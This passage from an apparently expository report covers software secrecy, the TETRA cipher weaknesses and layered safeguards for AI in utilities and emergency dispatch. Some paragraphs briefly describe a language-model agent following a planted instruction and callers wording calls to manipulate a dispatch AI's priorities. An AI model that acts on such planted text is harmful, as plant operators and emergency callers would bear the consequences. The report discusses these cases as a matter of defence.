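The row with a rate of 0.25 gives the strongest support for what NHS England did. An owner who closes code after years of public scrutiny keeps the benefit of past testing and slows attackers down. This gain depends entirely on attackers having no copy of the code. It shrinks over time because outside defenders can no longer search the code either, but it could last through a difficult year or two.

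The formula also leaves out how much effort attackers and defenders put into finding flaws. Thousands of people may examine a popular software library, while perhaps nobody outside a small town has ever looked at the script that formats its meter readings. Opening that code would help only attackers if nobody else examined it.

### Copies of the withdrawn code

For code that has already been public, premise 4 is mostly false. Critics of the closure were making copies before NHS England's deadline had passed. *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes a collection of withdrawn UK government repositories, with an index of what has disappeared. Much of the collection is website code and statistical analysis programs, and List doubts that losing it matters much in itself. GDS warns that researchers or attackers may have copied even little-known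 repositories.

A list of withdrawn repositories could also guide an attacker. It shows what an organization recently decided was too sensitive to leave public, or at least not worth defending in public, though it doesn't identify any flaws.

As soon as reports of the plan appeared, the FSFE also objected in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that attackers can still study the running systems. This is true, but for an online service they would have to send inputs from outside, which is slower than reading the source code.

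Closing the repositories does work for code written afterward. Old copies also become less accurate as developers change the software, so the benefit to NHS England may be larger in 2028 than it was in May 2026. Because closure takes two years to become useful, it is an odd response to a threat that NHS England expected within weeks.

### TETRA's secret ciphers

Code that was never published is a fairer test of secrecy. TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a digital radio standard that the European standards body ETSI adopted in 1995. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, 2023) reports that the vast majority of the world's police forces use it. CCC's *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end* notes that TETRA also carries control messages for pipelines and for electricity and water utilities.

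ETSI published the TETRA standard but kept its four encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, secret. Only radio makers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them, as Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. ETSI took the approach recommended in premise 4, and it had an advantage over NHS England because no public copies of the algorithms existed.

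TETRA's algorithms stayed secret until three researchers at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security company, extracted them from a radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first detailed public analysis of TETRA's security, and it described five vulnerabilities, two of them critical.

The most serious finding for utilities concerned TEA1. Its key is nominally 80 bits long, but a step inside the algorithm reduces it to 32 bits. This makes an eavesdropper's search for the key about 280 trillion times shorter, and an ordinary computer can try the roughly 4.3 billion remaining keys in minutes. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and attributed the algorithm's strength to the export controls of the time.

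Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* explains that TEA1 was meant for commercial users and restricted exports, while European emergency services were supposed to get TEA2. A European water company was therefore more likely than the local police to have TEA1, the weak cipher. The weakness had existed for 28 years, and the company couldn't have discovered it by reading the standard.

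ETSI had the most experience of keeping TETRA's radio encryption algorithms closed, but in November 2023, a few months after the findings came out, it announced that it would publish them, including newer ones intended to replace the originals.

Midnight Blue then examined TETRA's end-to-end encryption, an optional extra layer for the most sensitive users. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that confidentiality agreements had also kept that design from public scrutiny. The researchers extracted one version from a Sepura radio. Bokslag (2025) describes a deliberately weakened variant that reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits, and ways to insert false voice messages into an encrypted channel.

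In the new research, Midnight Blue found six vulnerabilities and confirmed all of them in experiments, some in its laboratory and some on real networks. The Stack lists four of the six as critical. In one demonstration, the researchers inserted false control messages of the kind utilities send to remote equipment. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports that another demonstration showed ETSI's fix for one of the 2023 flaws was inadequate.

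Defenders of secrecy can reply that it worked for a long time. No one published an attack on the ciphers for 28 years, and the first published attack took a specialist team with outside funding. Most criminals could not have managed it. But eavesdropping on radio leaves no trace, so the lack of known attacks before 2023 is weak evidence that there were none. Intelligence services are the attackers most likely to break a secret cipher. They have the money and patience to do it, and they don't publish what they find.

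It is also unfair to assume that open code would have been safe. Shellshock, a serious flaw in a widely used open-source program called Bash, went unreported from 1989 to 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but apparently nobody read the relevant lines closely enough to notice the flaw.

TEA1 is different because its weakness was a design decision, so somebody must have known about it from the beginning. A cryptographer who saw the algorithm could have easily spotted it. But secrecy hid the weakness from the utilities that bought the radios, so they had no reason to add their own protection. Midnight Blue considers TETRA's secret ciphers a violation of Kerckhoffs's principle, and Schneier notes in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* that ETSI refused for decades to let anyone examine them.

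Another argument for secrecy is that utilities can't replace a fleet of radios overnight, so publication in 2023 revealed a weakness to new attackers before many owners could fix it. Midnight Blue reduced this risk by warning manufacturers and authorities about a year and a half in advance. If ETSI had published the ciphers in 1995, buyers could have rejected TEA1 before anyone installed it, when a controller or radio is cheapest to fix.

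### Shared software for the grid

Premise 5, that defenders lose less from closure than attackers do, depends on how many defenders use the code. LF Energy, a branch of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, hosts open-source programs that power companies develop together. Linux Foundation's *Cybersecurity in Energy Infrastructure* (2023) lists three that were already in production:

| Project | What it does |
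|---|---|
| OpenSTEF | Forecasts the load on the grid |
| CoMPAS | Configures the equipment in a substation |
| SEAPATH | Provides a common platform for automation and protection in digital substations |

The French grid operator RTE and the software company Savoir-faire Linux developed the SEAPATH software, and GE, which makes grid equipment, contributes to it. Each change goes through more than 700 automated tests in two laboratories, which a small utility could not pay for alone. If every company kept its own private copy, each would have to find and fix the same flaws separately, and an attacker would need only one copy with an unfixed flaw.

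Utilities would also lose the ability to repair their own equipment. If a supplier goes bankrupt, a plant with the source code can pay another company to correct a flaw, while a plant without it can only isolate or replace the device. This loss is much larger for a water plant with a 20-year-old PLC than for an office that buys new computers every four years. Advocates of closed code usually don't mention it.

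The Linux Foundation promotes open source, and its paper doesn't count the flaws that outsiders found in these programs. The number of tests measures effort, and 700 tests may still miss a serious flaw. The paper acknowledges that transparency improves security only if a "robust community" supports the project. In a survey it cites, 64% of energy companies and other stakeholders reported using more open-source than closed software, although security was still among the main barriers to adopting open-source software. Wide use doesn't mean that many people review the code, since a company can run OpenSTEF for years without reading any of it.

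One possible compromise is for utilities to share code, tests and fixes within a private group, which is close to what Swire called information sharing. This would exclude academics and independent researchers, including people like the three who found TETRA's flaws. The group would also have to trust every member and contractor with a copy. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a program that only a few companies use, but so many people would need access to a platform meant to run substations in many countries that its code would hardly be secret.

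Premise 5 is therefore weak for shared grid software with active contributors. It is much stronger for a one-off program that a single employee maintains and nobody else has examined, because its defenders lose almost nothing by closing it.

### The exception rule for a controller and a dispatch tool

The GDS rule applies to British public bodies, but any operator can use its three questions. One hypothetical example is a substation controller that opens and closes breakers and can be updated only during a yearly outage. Another is a dispatch tool that transcribes emergency calls and suggests a priority for each.

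| | Grid controller | Dispatch tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A skilled group with a way into the substation's network | Anyone who can call or text the center |
| **What publication adds** | A faster search of a program that the group could extract from a purchased unit | A first look at a program that runs only on the supplier's servers |
| **Path to harm** | Reach the controller, use an unpatched flaw and open breakers | Word a call so that the tool ranks it too high, and take an ambulance from someone else |
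| **Time to install a fix** | Up to a year | Usually a day or two |

Whether to open the controller's code depends on the version. The supplier should open the code of a new model before utilities install it, so that outside reviewers can find flaws while they are still easy to fix. An older version can stay closed if it has never been public and utilities can't update it until the next outage. In Anderson's terms, publishing it now would speed up attackers without making the device more secure. This exception should end at the outage, or earlier if the utility cuts off the routes an attacker could use to reach the controller. The substation's own settings and network addresses should stay private in any case.

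Under GDS's rule, a system qualifies for an exception only if it already meets the minimum standard, which requires its owner to show that agreed patching deadlines are being met. If "deadline" means a few days, the controller fails, and GDS advises repairing or retiring it. A utility could meet the intent of the standard by agreeing to patch at each outage and to restrict access in the meantime. The guidance was plainly written with websites in mind, and a version for OT would need to specify whether that is enough.

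The conclusion for the dispatch tool is nearly the opposite. An attacker would learn more from published code, because there is no unit to buy and take apart, and anyone can reach the tool by phone. But the supplier can correct the tool within days, so outside scrutiny quickly makes it safer. The center should publish most of the code but withhold the parts that show which words raise or lower a call's priority, such as keyword lists, score thresholds and the instructions given to a language model.

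Keeping those parts private also makes it harder for outsiders to investigate errors. If the tool ranks strokes below minor crashes whenever the caller has a strong accent, outsiders need the rules, or a way to test them, to find out why. Independent reviewers should therefore see everything, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The exception also shouldn't become permanent, as NHS England's temporary one may. If a caller can move an ambulance just by choosing certain words, the center has to fix that, and the exception should last only until it does.

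## Isolation, testing and fallback

Some flaws will remain whether suppliers open their code or close it, and however quickly plants patch. Engineers therefore plan for the day an attacker uses one, and try to limit the damage. The measures are easier to judge at a single plant, so suppose the water company buys an AI that recommends when to run its pumps. (The plant and its numbers are invented.)

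Two pumps fill a 1,000-cubic-meter tank that supplies the town. Each pump delivers 200 cubic meters an hour, and the town uses 150 an hour in the evening. The bottom 30% of the tank is reserved for firefighting. Until now, a PLC has started a pump when the tank fell to 60% and stopped it at 90%. The AI runs on the supplier's servers, forecasts demand and sends back a daily schedule that moves pumping to hours when electricity is cheap.

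### Separation and permissions

Network segmentation divides a plant's computers into zones and lets only approved traffic pass between them. If a clerk opens an infected e-mail, the attacker gets into the office zone but still has to find a way across to the PLC. Segmentation does little against an attacker who has a valid password for both sides. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that 31% of the control-system incidents in the 2026 SANS survey involved stolen or misused credentials that IT and OT shared. Another 24% involved an exploited firewall or other device at the network's edge, so the barrier itself can be the way in. (The categories may overlap.)

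John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that operators can't isolate some legacy systems without causing serious operational problems (*New report urges stronger OT security*, 2026). He thinks much official advice ignores this.

The plant can send the pump AI the tank levels and flow readings it needs without giving the supplier, or anyone who breaks into the supplier's servers, a way into the plant. CISA and its partners prefer that the plant send only the features or summaries a model requires, through a one-way link with a buffer that staff can audit.

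The schedule still has to come back into the plant. An hourly on/off schedule for two pumps over 24 hours contains only 48 yes-or-no values, so a small program at the plant can reject any file that contains anything else. This keeps out malicious code but not a harmful schedule in the correct format.

Limited permissions restrict what the AI can do if an attacker takes control of it. The pump AI can read levels and propose a schedule, but its account can't reprogram the PLC or change the chlorine dose. Similar limits prevent a language-model agent from opening a breaker if it follows a planted instruction, though the agent can still give bad advice to someone who can open it.

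### Limits outside the model

The PLC follows the approved schedule, but it starts a pump whenever the tank falls to 35%, and the AI can't change that threshold. Suppose the tank is 80% full at 5 p.m. and the schedule keeps both pumps off until 11 p.m. The tank would be empty at 10:20 p.m. without the threshold, but the PLC starts a pump at 8 p.m. and the level slowly rises.

The limit works whether the bad schedule came from an attack, corrupted training data or an ordinary mistake, because the PLC checks only the state of the tank. Xia's gate, which sat outside the models, was immune to the planted note for a similar reason.

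An attacker who can reprogram the PLC can remove the limit. A schedule can also do harm within the limit, for instance by running the pumps when electricity is most expensive or by keeping the tank so full that water sits there for days and loses its chlorine.

### What human approval adds

The joint guidance suggests putting an advisory model's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. For a model that updates control logic itself, the agencies want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement.

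Human approval suits the pump AI because there is time for it. Even with both pumps off, the tank takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to fall from 80% to the fire reserve in the evening. But a load-balancing model inside a PLC may act within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each action. Thapa and colleagues call this problem the speed-oversight gap.

Having enough time to review a schedule doesn't ensure that an operator will review it carefully. If the AI revised its schedule every hour, an operator would have 8,760 schedules a year to approve. If one in 1,000 were unsafe, an unsafe one would appear about every six weeks. Most people would be approving schedules out of habit by then, even without the fatigue and time pressure of the grid scenario.

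The plant can measure how well operators catch unsafe schedules by occasionally inserting a deliberately bad one, with the pumps protected, and counting how many they reject. If they catch half, approval cuts the unsafe schedules that reach the PLC from about nine a year to four or five. That reduction is useful, but approval is still far too weak to be the plant's main protection. A single daily schedule would also give staff far fewer approvals and more time for each.

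An operator whose approval screen shows only the AI's explanation is checking the model against itself. It would be better for the screen to show the tank level that the schedule should produce, worked out by a simple calculation on the plant's own computer.

### Independent sensors and the switch back

The AI, the operator and the PLC's limit all depend on the same level sensor. If an attacker freezes its reading at 80%, they all fail together, so multiplying the failure rates of separate protections can mislead. If operators miss half of the bad schedules and the PLC's limit fails one time in 100, multiplying those rates gives one bad schedule in 200 getting past both, but a false reading can defeat both every time.

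Flow meters can reveal the problem within an hour. With the pumps off and 150 cubic meters flowing out, the level should fall by 15 percentage points, so a level reading that hasn't changed by 6 p.m. is suspicious. An attacker who also alters the outflow meter can make the two readings agree, much as in the false-data attacks on the grid.

A float switch set at 30% and wired directly to a pump's starter would still start the pump at 8:20 p.m., and an attacker would have to visit the site to tamper with it. The joint guidance also recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses.

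Finally, the agencies advise owners to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI. Here the pumps could return to the old 60-to-90% rule if a schedule failed to arrive, the flow check failed, or the demand forecast was more than 15% off for three days in a row.

Thresholds that switch a plant to its fallback catch drift and crude attacks, but a patient attacker can stay just below them, and another may cross them on purpose to force the switch. The fallback therefore has to be safe by itself, and a person should decide when to turn the AI back on.

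### Evidence for an assessor

An assessor can take the pump AI's failure states one at a time and ask for proof that something catches each of them.

| Failure state | What catches it | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No schedule arrives | The PLC returns to the 60-to-90% rule at a set time | A recorded test in which staff unplugged the link |
| The file contains something other than the 48 values | The checking program rejects it | Results from deliberately malformed files |
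| The schedule would drain the tank | The PLC starts a pump at 35% | Harmful schedules run on a real PLC, including during a simulated fire, when one pump may not be enough |
| The level reading is falsely high | The flow check, then the float switch | A wiring diagram showing that the switch and the sensor share nothing, and the date someone last lifted the float |
| Water stays in the tank too long | A chlorine probe at the outlet | Laboratory samples that match the probe |
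| The demand forecast drifts | The 15% threshold | A replay of past heat waves showing when the plant would have switched back |
| The schedule is safe but wasteful | A weekly comparison with the cost of the old rule | Electricity bills and the calculation |
| An update makes the model worse | Tests before installation, and a saved older version | A timed exercise in restoring that version |

Most of this evidence concerns the PLC, the wiring and the staff. A supplier could show that its forecasts are 98% accurate without providing any of it.

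The monitoring that the joint guidance proposes for a read-only maintenance model would also work here. It includes logs, a statistical check for unusual outputs, and regular tests in which a red team tries to make the system fail. The agencies also want owners to compare the number of false alarms with that of real events. Operators will soon start to ignore a flow check that raises ten false alarms for each real problem.

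### From the test rig to the live plant

CISA and its partners set out a testing sequence that moves toward the real process in steps:

1. Engineers start on equipment built for testing. A rough simulation is enough at this stage, because it lets them find and correct mistakes quickly. They might replay three years of the town's water use against the pump AI in an afternoon.
2. They then use a more realistic system that is still separate from production, with hardware in the loop. This means connecting a real controller to a simulated process. The plant's model of PLC would run the schedule while a computer imitates the pumps and the tank.
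3. Only after enough testing outside production do they move the AI to the live plant, where testing continues.

The hardware step can reveal problems that simulation alone misses, such as a PLC that responds too slowly or reads liters as cubic meters. The agencies allow virtual controllers where engineers don't need to model physical effects. They also advise against exposing live plant data in the test system, which may be less secure. A plant without a test rig can ask the supplier what it tested, and on which operating systems and protocols.

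A cautious way to begin at the live plant is to have the AI produce schedules that nobody follows, then compare them with what the operators did. But after 30 days without an unsafe schedule, the chance of one on any given day could still be nearly 10% (at the 95% confidence level). To bring that figure down to 1%, the plant would need about 300 such days.

Retraining at least partly restarts the count of days of experience, since the new version may fail where the old one didn't. The joint guidance recommends both regular updates and thorough testing, but these conflict, because a plant that retrains its model every month will never have 300 days of experience with one version. Testing the new version on old data helps, but those data contain few emergencies and probably no attacks, so engineers also have to write hostile test cases by hand. The limits outside the model change less often,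 so evidence about them stays useful for longer.

### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues call an AI deployment bounded when the owner deliberately limits the system's authority, its connections and the harm a mistake can cause, and keeps a way to undo its actions. They want bounded deployment to be the default for safety-critical or irreversible actions. The pump AI qualifies because it proposes 48 values, has no standing access to the plant, and can't drain the tank unless several other things also fail.

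This approach fits the joint guidance, which states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. The agencies cite hallucination and the risk that closely linked automated actions will spread a failure. Under this guidance, a language model could still explain the pump schedule to an operator, for example, as long as the PLC determines when the tank is too low.

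The guidance does not specify whether an assistant's advice counts as a decision. This matters when an operator simply accepts the advice, as in the grid scenario.

The CSIRO review also proposes five criteria for judging whether a security technique will work in infrastructure. Each contrasts what researchers tend to measure with what an operator needs.

| Criterion | What research tends to measure | What an operator needs to know |
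|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | How accurately and quickly software flags a problem | How long it takes from the first unsafe behavior until the process is safe again |
| Explainability and interpretability | Which inputs influenced the output | Whether to trust, override or switch off the AI, in the time available |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to one type of attack on a standard dataset | Whether the system stays safe when an attacker combines several types |
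| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Where components came from and who signed them | Which components the plant has, and how fast it can restore an earlier version |
| Incident response | Separate tools for monitoring, logging and quarantine | Who can isolate the model, preserve the evidence, call the supplier and keep the service running |

Latency is the easiest measure to apply to the pumps. In the evening, the plant has 3 hours and 20 minutes before the tank falls to the fire reserve. If the alert comes after an hour, the operator takes 30 minutes to notice it, and reaching the on-call engineer takes another hour, then only 50 minutes remain. A better detector might save a few minutes, but letting the operator switch off the AI without calling anyone would save an hour.

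The review offers the criteria for analyzing techniques, not as a compliance standard, and sets no pass marks. It also lists bounded architectures among the problems that still need research. Engineers have long used the individual parts, such as read-only access and fixed limits, but researchers haven't yet shown how well they work together around an AI agent in a plant full of old equipment and suppliers' proprietary products.

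### Fallback without practice

A plant that switches off its pump AI normally falls back on conventional automation. If an attack has also disabled the central control system, staff have to run the process by hand.

The SANS figure of 15% concerns the second situation. According to Zorz, SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Of 696 practitioners, 15% said they were fully capable and 34% partially capable, while 40% didn't know. That leaves about 11% for any other answer, so the survey doesn't show that the remaining 85% would have to stop.

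The margin of error would be about three percentage points if the respondents were a random sample, but they probably weren't. They also don't represent utilities in particular. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* reports that energy was the largest industry in the previous year's survey, at only 20% of respondents (Christopher, 2025). Seven vendors sponsored the 2026 survey, including several that sell monitoring tools. Even so, "don't know" is a worrying answer from the people who would have to do the work.

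A lack of staff alone can prevent a utility from running manually for 48 hours. Suppose a water company has ten pumping stations, each of which needs one person at all times in manual mode. Running them all for 48 hours takes 480 hours of work. Eight operators could supply only 384, even if they worked without a break.

Security executives are more optimistic. In a smaller SANS survey, every executive who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the office network. Some 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage for a while on manual controls. Hinton points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS doesn't disclose how many executives replied. "For a while" might mean less than 48 hours, so both groups could be right.

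More organizations have written plans than have tested them. In an earlier SANS Institute survey, 56% of organizations said they had documented and exercised a plan to run their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity. But running at reduced capacity for an afternoon is much easier than maintaining full production for two days. Christopher found that 66% had backup, recovery or failover procedures for OT, but only a third tested or simulated a recovery.

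Regular testing doesn't appear to be increasing. The share of organizations that tested their resilience plans at least annually was 32% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. In both years, 16% had never formally tested them. The people who would operate equipment by hand are also often missing from exercises. Executives told SANS that 83% of their programs require office IT security staff to attend, but only 58% require plant managers and frontline operators.

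Organizations that test every year and include control systems in their continuity plans expect to recover faster. Of these, 46% thought they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. This may be because practice speeds recovery, or because well-funded organizations both practice more and recover faster. The figures are only estimates, and Hinton cites a finding by the data-backup company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

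AI can make the lack of practice worse. The joint guidance warns that staff who rely on it may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Many plants already depend on a few experienced people, and 68% of the SANS respondents said that losing one or two would delay their response or put operations at severe risk. If the experienced staff retire after the AI has set every schedule for five years, their replacements may never have filled the tank without it.

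Running the pump plant on the old rule for one day a month gives up only about 3% of the AI's savings and confirms each month that the fallback works. Manual operation needs a separate exercise, preferably on a night shift, when the plant has the fewest people. Emergency centers also need separate exercises for working without an AI transcript and working without dispatch software, since the second is much harder.

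### What isolation costs

AI is useful partly because it can combine data from many places and act on them quickly. A utility that cuts an AI system's connections and requires a person to approve every action may therefore question whether the system is still worth its cost.

The pump AI loses little when isolated. It has to receive readings and return 48 values a day, and its savings come mainly from electricity prices that the company knows in advance. However, it can no longer react to afternoon changes in demand. A small model inside a PLC needs no outside connection, and EPRI's assistant for grid alarms can run on a local computer. For these systems, isolation mostly means slower updates and less help from the supplier.

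Isolation sacrifices much more where the benefit comes from coordinating many sites. A utility can't manage thousands of solar installations with a daily file and a signature. Protective limits can also block safe actions, as when Xia's stricter gate rejected some safe requests to export solar power. A utility may reasonably accept that loss to avoid damaging voltages, or pay for more protected meters so that the gate can be less strict.

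Defensive AI raises the same problem. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 OT Cyber Coalition report based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, calls for the US government to make resilience a central aim of AI security policy, and for AI defenses in OT. A detector can work on a copy of the network traffic that the plant sends out through a one-way link. Software that blocks attacks automatically needs a connection back into the plant, and a false alarm could then stop a pump. Most plants would do better to start with detection alone.

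The joint guidance tells owners to ask, before buying any AI, whether an established technology would meet the need. Isolation makes the AI harder to justify, because it has to be worth its price with the restrictions in place. At the water plant, the alternative is a timer that fills the tank at night, and the company doesn't need the AI if the timer saves nearly as much.

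## Who checks these systems

No single organization holds all the evidence needed to trust the pump AI. The supplier knows the model and its code, while the water company, as operator, knows the plant and is responsible for the town's water. An assessor checks the evidence and may work for a certification company, a consultancy or a separate department of the utility. A regulator decides what evidence the law requires and can penalize a company that doesn't have it.

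Some tests aren't clearly any one party's job. For example, the supplier might test the model on clean data and the contractor who installs it might test the connection, but no one might test the model on readings from the plant's aging level sensor. The joint guidance on AI in OT, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC (Australia's cyber security center), recommends agreeing on everyone's role in advance, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident.

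### What each party hands over

| Document | Who writes it | What a reader can learn | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software components in a product | Supplier | Whether a newly reported flaw may be in the product | Whether an attacker can reach the flaw, and which data trained a model |
| Model inventory | Operator | Which models and versions run where, and what depends on them | AI tools that staff use without approval |
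| Test report | Supplier or assessor | How the product behaved in the cases somebody tried | Other cases and later versions |
| Audit report | Assessor | Whether a company follows its procedures and the rules | Whether those procedures would stop an attack |
| Incident report | Operator or supplier | What failed, and whether other sites should act | Failures that nobody noticed |

When someone finds a flaw in an open-source library, a plant with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every device can see within minutes which devices contain that library. Without SBOMs, the plant has to wait for each supplier to check.

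CISA and ASD's ACSC also want suppliers to tell customers if they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would help with the anomaly detector's blind spot, which may never have a patch and so may never be in a patch announcement.

An owner can ask for proof of the supplier's audits instead of doing its own. That is sensible for a company with eight operators, but the proof should state the date, the product version and what the auditor examined. An audit of the supplier's office network does not show that its detector can recognize an underdose.

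### Assurance cases

An assurance case arranges these documents into a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. A short one for the pump AI might look like this:

- Claim: no schedule from the AI can drain the tank below the fire reserve during normal use.
- Argument: the PLC starts a pump at 35% whatever the schedule contains, the AI can't change that threshold, and one pump delivers more water than the town uses.
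- Evidence: a recorded test of the PLC, a list of the AI account's permissions, and a measurement showing that each pump delivers 200 cubic meters an hour.

The claim could be false even if all of this evidence is correct. The town uses 150 cubic meters an hour on an ordinary evening, but an assessor who reads the flow records might find 230 during a heat wave. After the pump started, the tank would still lose 30 cubic meters an hour and would reach the fire reserve in an hour and 40 minutes. The company could fix this by having the PLC start both pumps. The mistake is fairly easy to find because the argument includes its assumption about demand, which a folder of test reports would not.

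An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An assessor should therefore look for ways the claim could be false, and do so again when the supplier retrains the model.

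### Inspecting code without publishing it

A supplier can let an assessor examine confidential code without giving anyone a copy:

1. The supplier puts the code on a computer with no outside connection, and the assessor signs a confidentiality agreement.
2. The assessor reads the code, searches it with automated tools and tests the working product.
3. The assessor turns the code into a running program and compares it with the program on a device that a customer has bought. If they match, customers have what the assessor inspected.
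4. Customers receive a report that names the version, the tests and the general kinds of flaw found. The supplier gets the details.

Even a well-funded inspection can fail at the third step. From 2010, a center in England examined telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, under an oversight board that the NCSC later chaired. The board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because inspectors still had trouble confirming that the code they examined matched the software in use. In one product, they found 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions.

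This compares well with TETRA, whose buyers got no such warning about TEA1. An inspection helps buyers only if the inspector is independent and can report unfavorable findings.

A model that runs on the supplier's servers is harder to inspect because the assessor can't buy a device to test, and the supplier can replace the model overnight. The assessor needs a record of every version and the right to test the live service without warning the supplier.

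The EU's AI Act also lets a national authority demand the source code of a high-risk system if the authority needs the code to judge compliance and has found documents and tests insufficient. The authority must keep the code confidential.

### The main regimes

| Regime | Whom it binds | Who verifies | Rules specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Certification companies, or the operator itself | None in its main technical parts |
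| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid in the US and much of Canada | Regional bodies such as ReliabilityFirst | None |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organizations in 18 sectors across the EU | National authorities | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of digital products in the EU | Usually the maker, with national authorities checking later | Compliance can count toward the AI Act |
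| NIS Regulations 2018 | Larger operators of essential services in the UK | Sector regulators | None |
| AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Usually the supplier, with national authorities checking later | The whole law |

IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for control systems. A plant's owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them, called conduits. The owner then gives each zone a target security level. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means, level 3 against sophisticated attackers who know control systems, and level 4 against such attackers with extensive resources.

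The series separates the security a product can provide from the security a plant achieves with it. A PLC may be capable of level 2 but still give almost no protection if the plant kept the factory password. Other parts cover how suppliers design, test and repair their products.

AI weakens the reasoning behind the levels, which depend on an attacker's skill and resources. A small plant may have chosen level 2 because it expected no attacker with control-system skills. The Siemens campaign suggests that AI can now give people some of those skills. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current international AI standards mostly suit IT, that AI decisions can be hard to audit, and that AI may not meet the safety standards OT requires.

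NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory and cover access, training, suppliers, equipment changes, patching, recovery and incident reports. At least every three years, auditors visit the organizations that run the transmission grid, and US penalties can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, which shows that the audits have consequences but also that a large utility can break many rules before anyone stops it.

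A utility that installs AI in a protected control center has to control access to the software and check that changes don't weaken security, but it doesn't have to show that the model's forecasts are right.

### NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and UK law

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, requires energy and water companies to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and holds senior managers responsible for this. After a significant incident, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. National authorities can inspect the most important organizations at any time, but usually examine the others only after a sign of trouble. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not reported doing so in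 full.

The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the manufacturer of a programmable logic controller (PLC), not on the plant that uses it. Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027. They include secure design, a software bill of materials for regulators, and security updates, normally for at least five years. A plant uses this equipment for twenty years, so it may run for many years without security updates.

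The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send details. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix, and must also tell affected users. The duty covers products already in use, so it would apply to a PLC sold in 2014. But it doesn't cover a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting, and a quick report doesn't let the plant shut down any sooner to install a fix.

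In the UK, the NIS Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to manage security risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. For drinking water, they apply to suppliers serving at least 200,000 people. Regulators use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which lists outcomes for operators to demonstrate. The regulations don't mention AI, but the NCSC added AI risks to the framework in 2025. In November 2025, the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to bring more suppliers under the regulations. The existing duties apply until the bill's main provisions take effect.

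### Which AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for high-risk systems, including those listed in Annex III. One entry covers AI used in safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches responders or sets their priority.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A tool used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would be dangerous.

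The chlorine detector probably qualifies because its purpose is to catch a dangerous dose. The pump AI is meant to save electricity, so whether it qualifies depends on what happens when it fails. With the PLC's limit in place, the AI's supplier could argue that a bad schedule endangers nobody. But another customer might have no such limit, and the supplier may not know.

The Commission gives examples from its draft guidelines in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

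| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Sensing pressure in a drinking water network | Yes |
| Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Finding anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No |
| Warning a grid control center of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No |
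| Ranking emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Listening to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | Yes |
| Transcribing an emergency call and picking out keywords | No |

The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the test for infrastructure a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The test is also hard to apply, because the two anomaly detectors could be the same software with different descriptions in the manual. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but excludes imbalance forecasting because the link to harm isn't direct. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's preamble, likewise describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. The grid assistant that misled a tired operator also caused damage indirectly.

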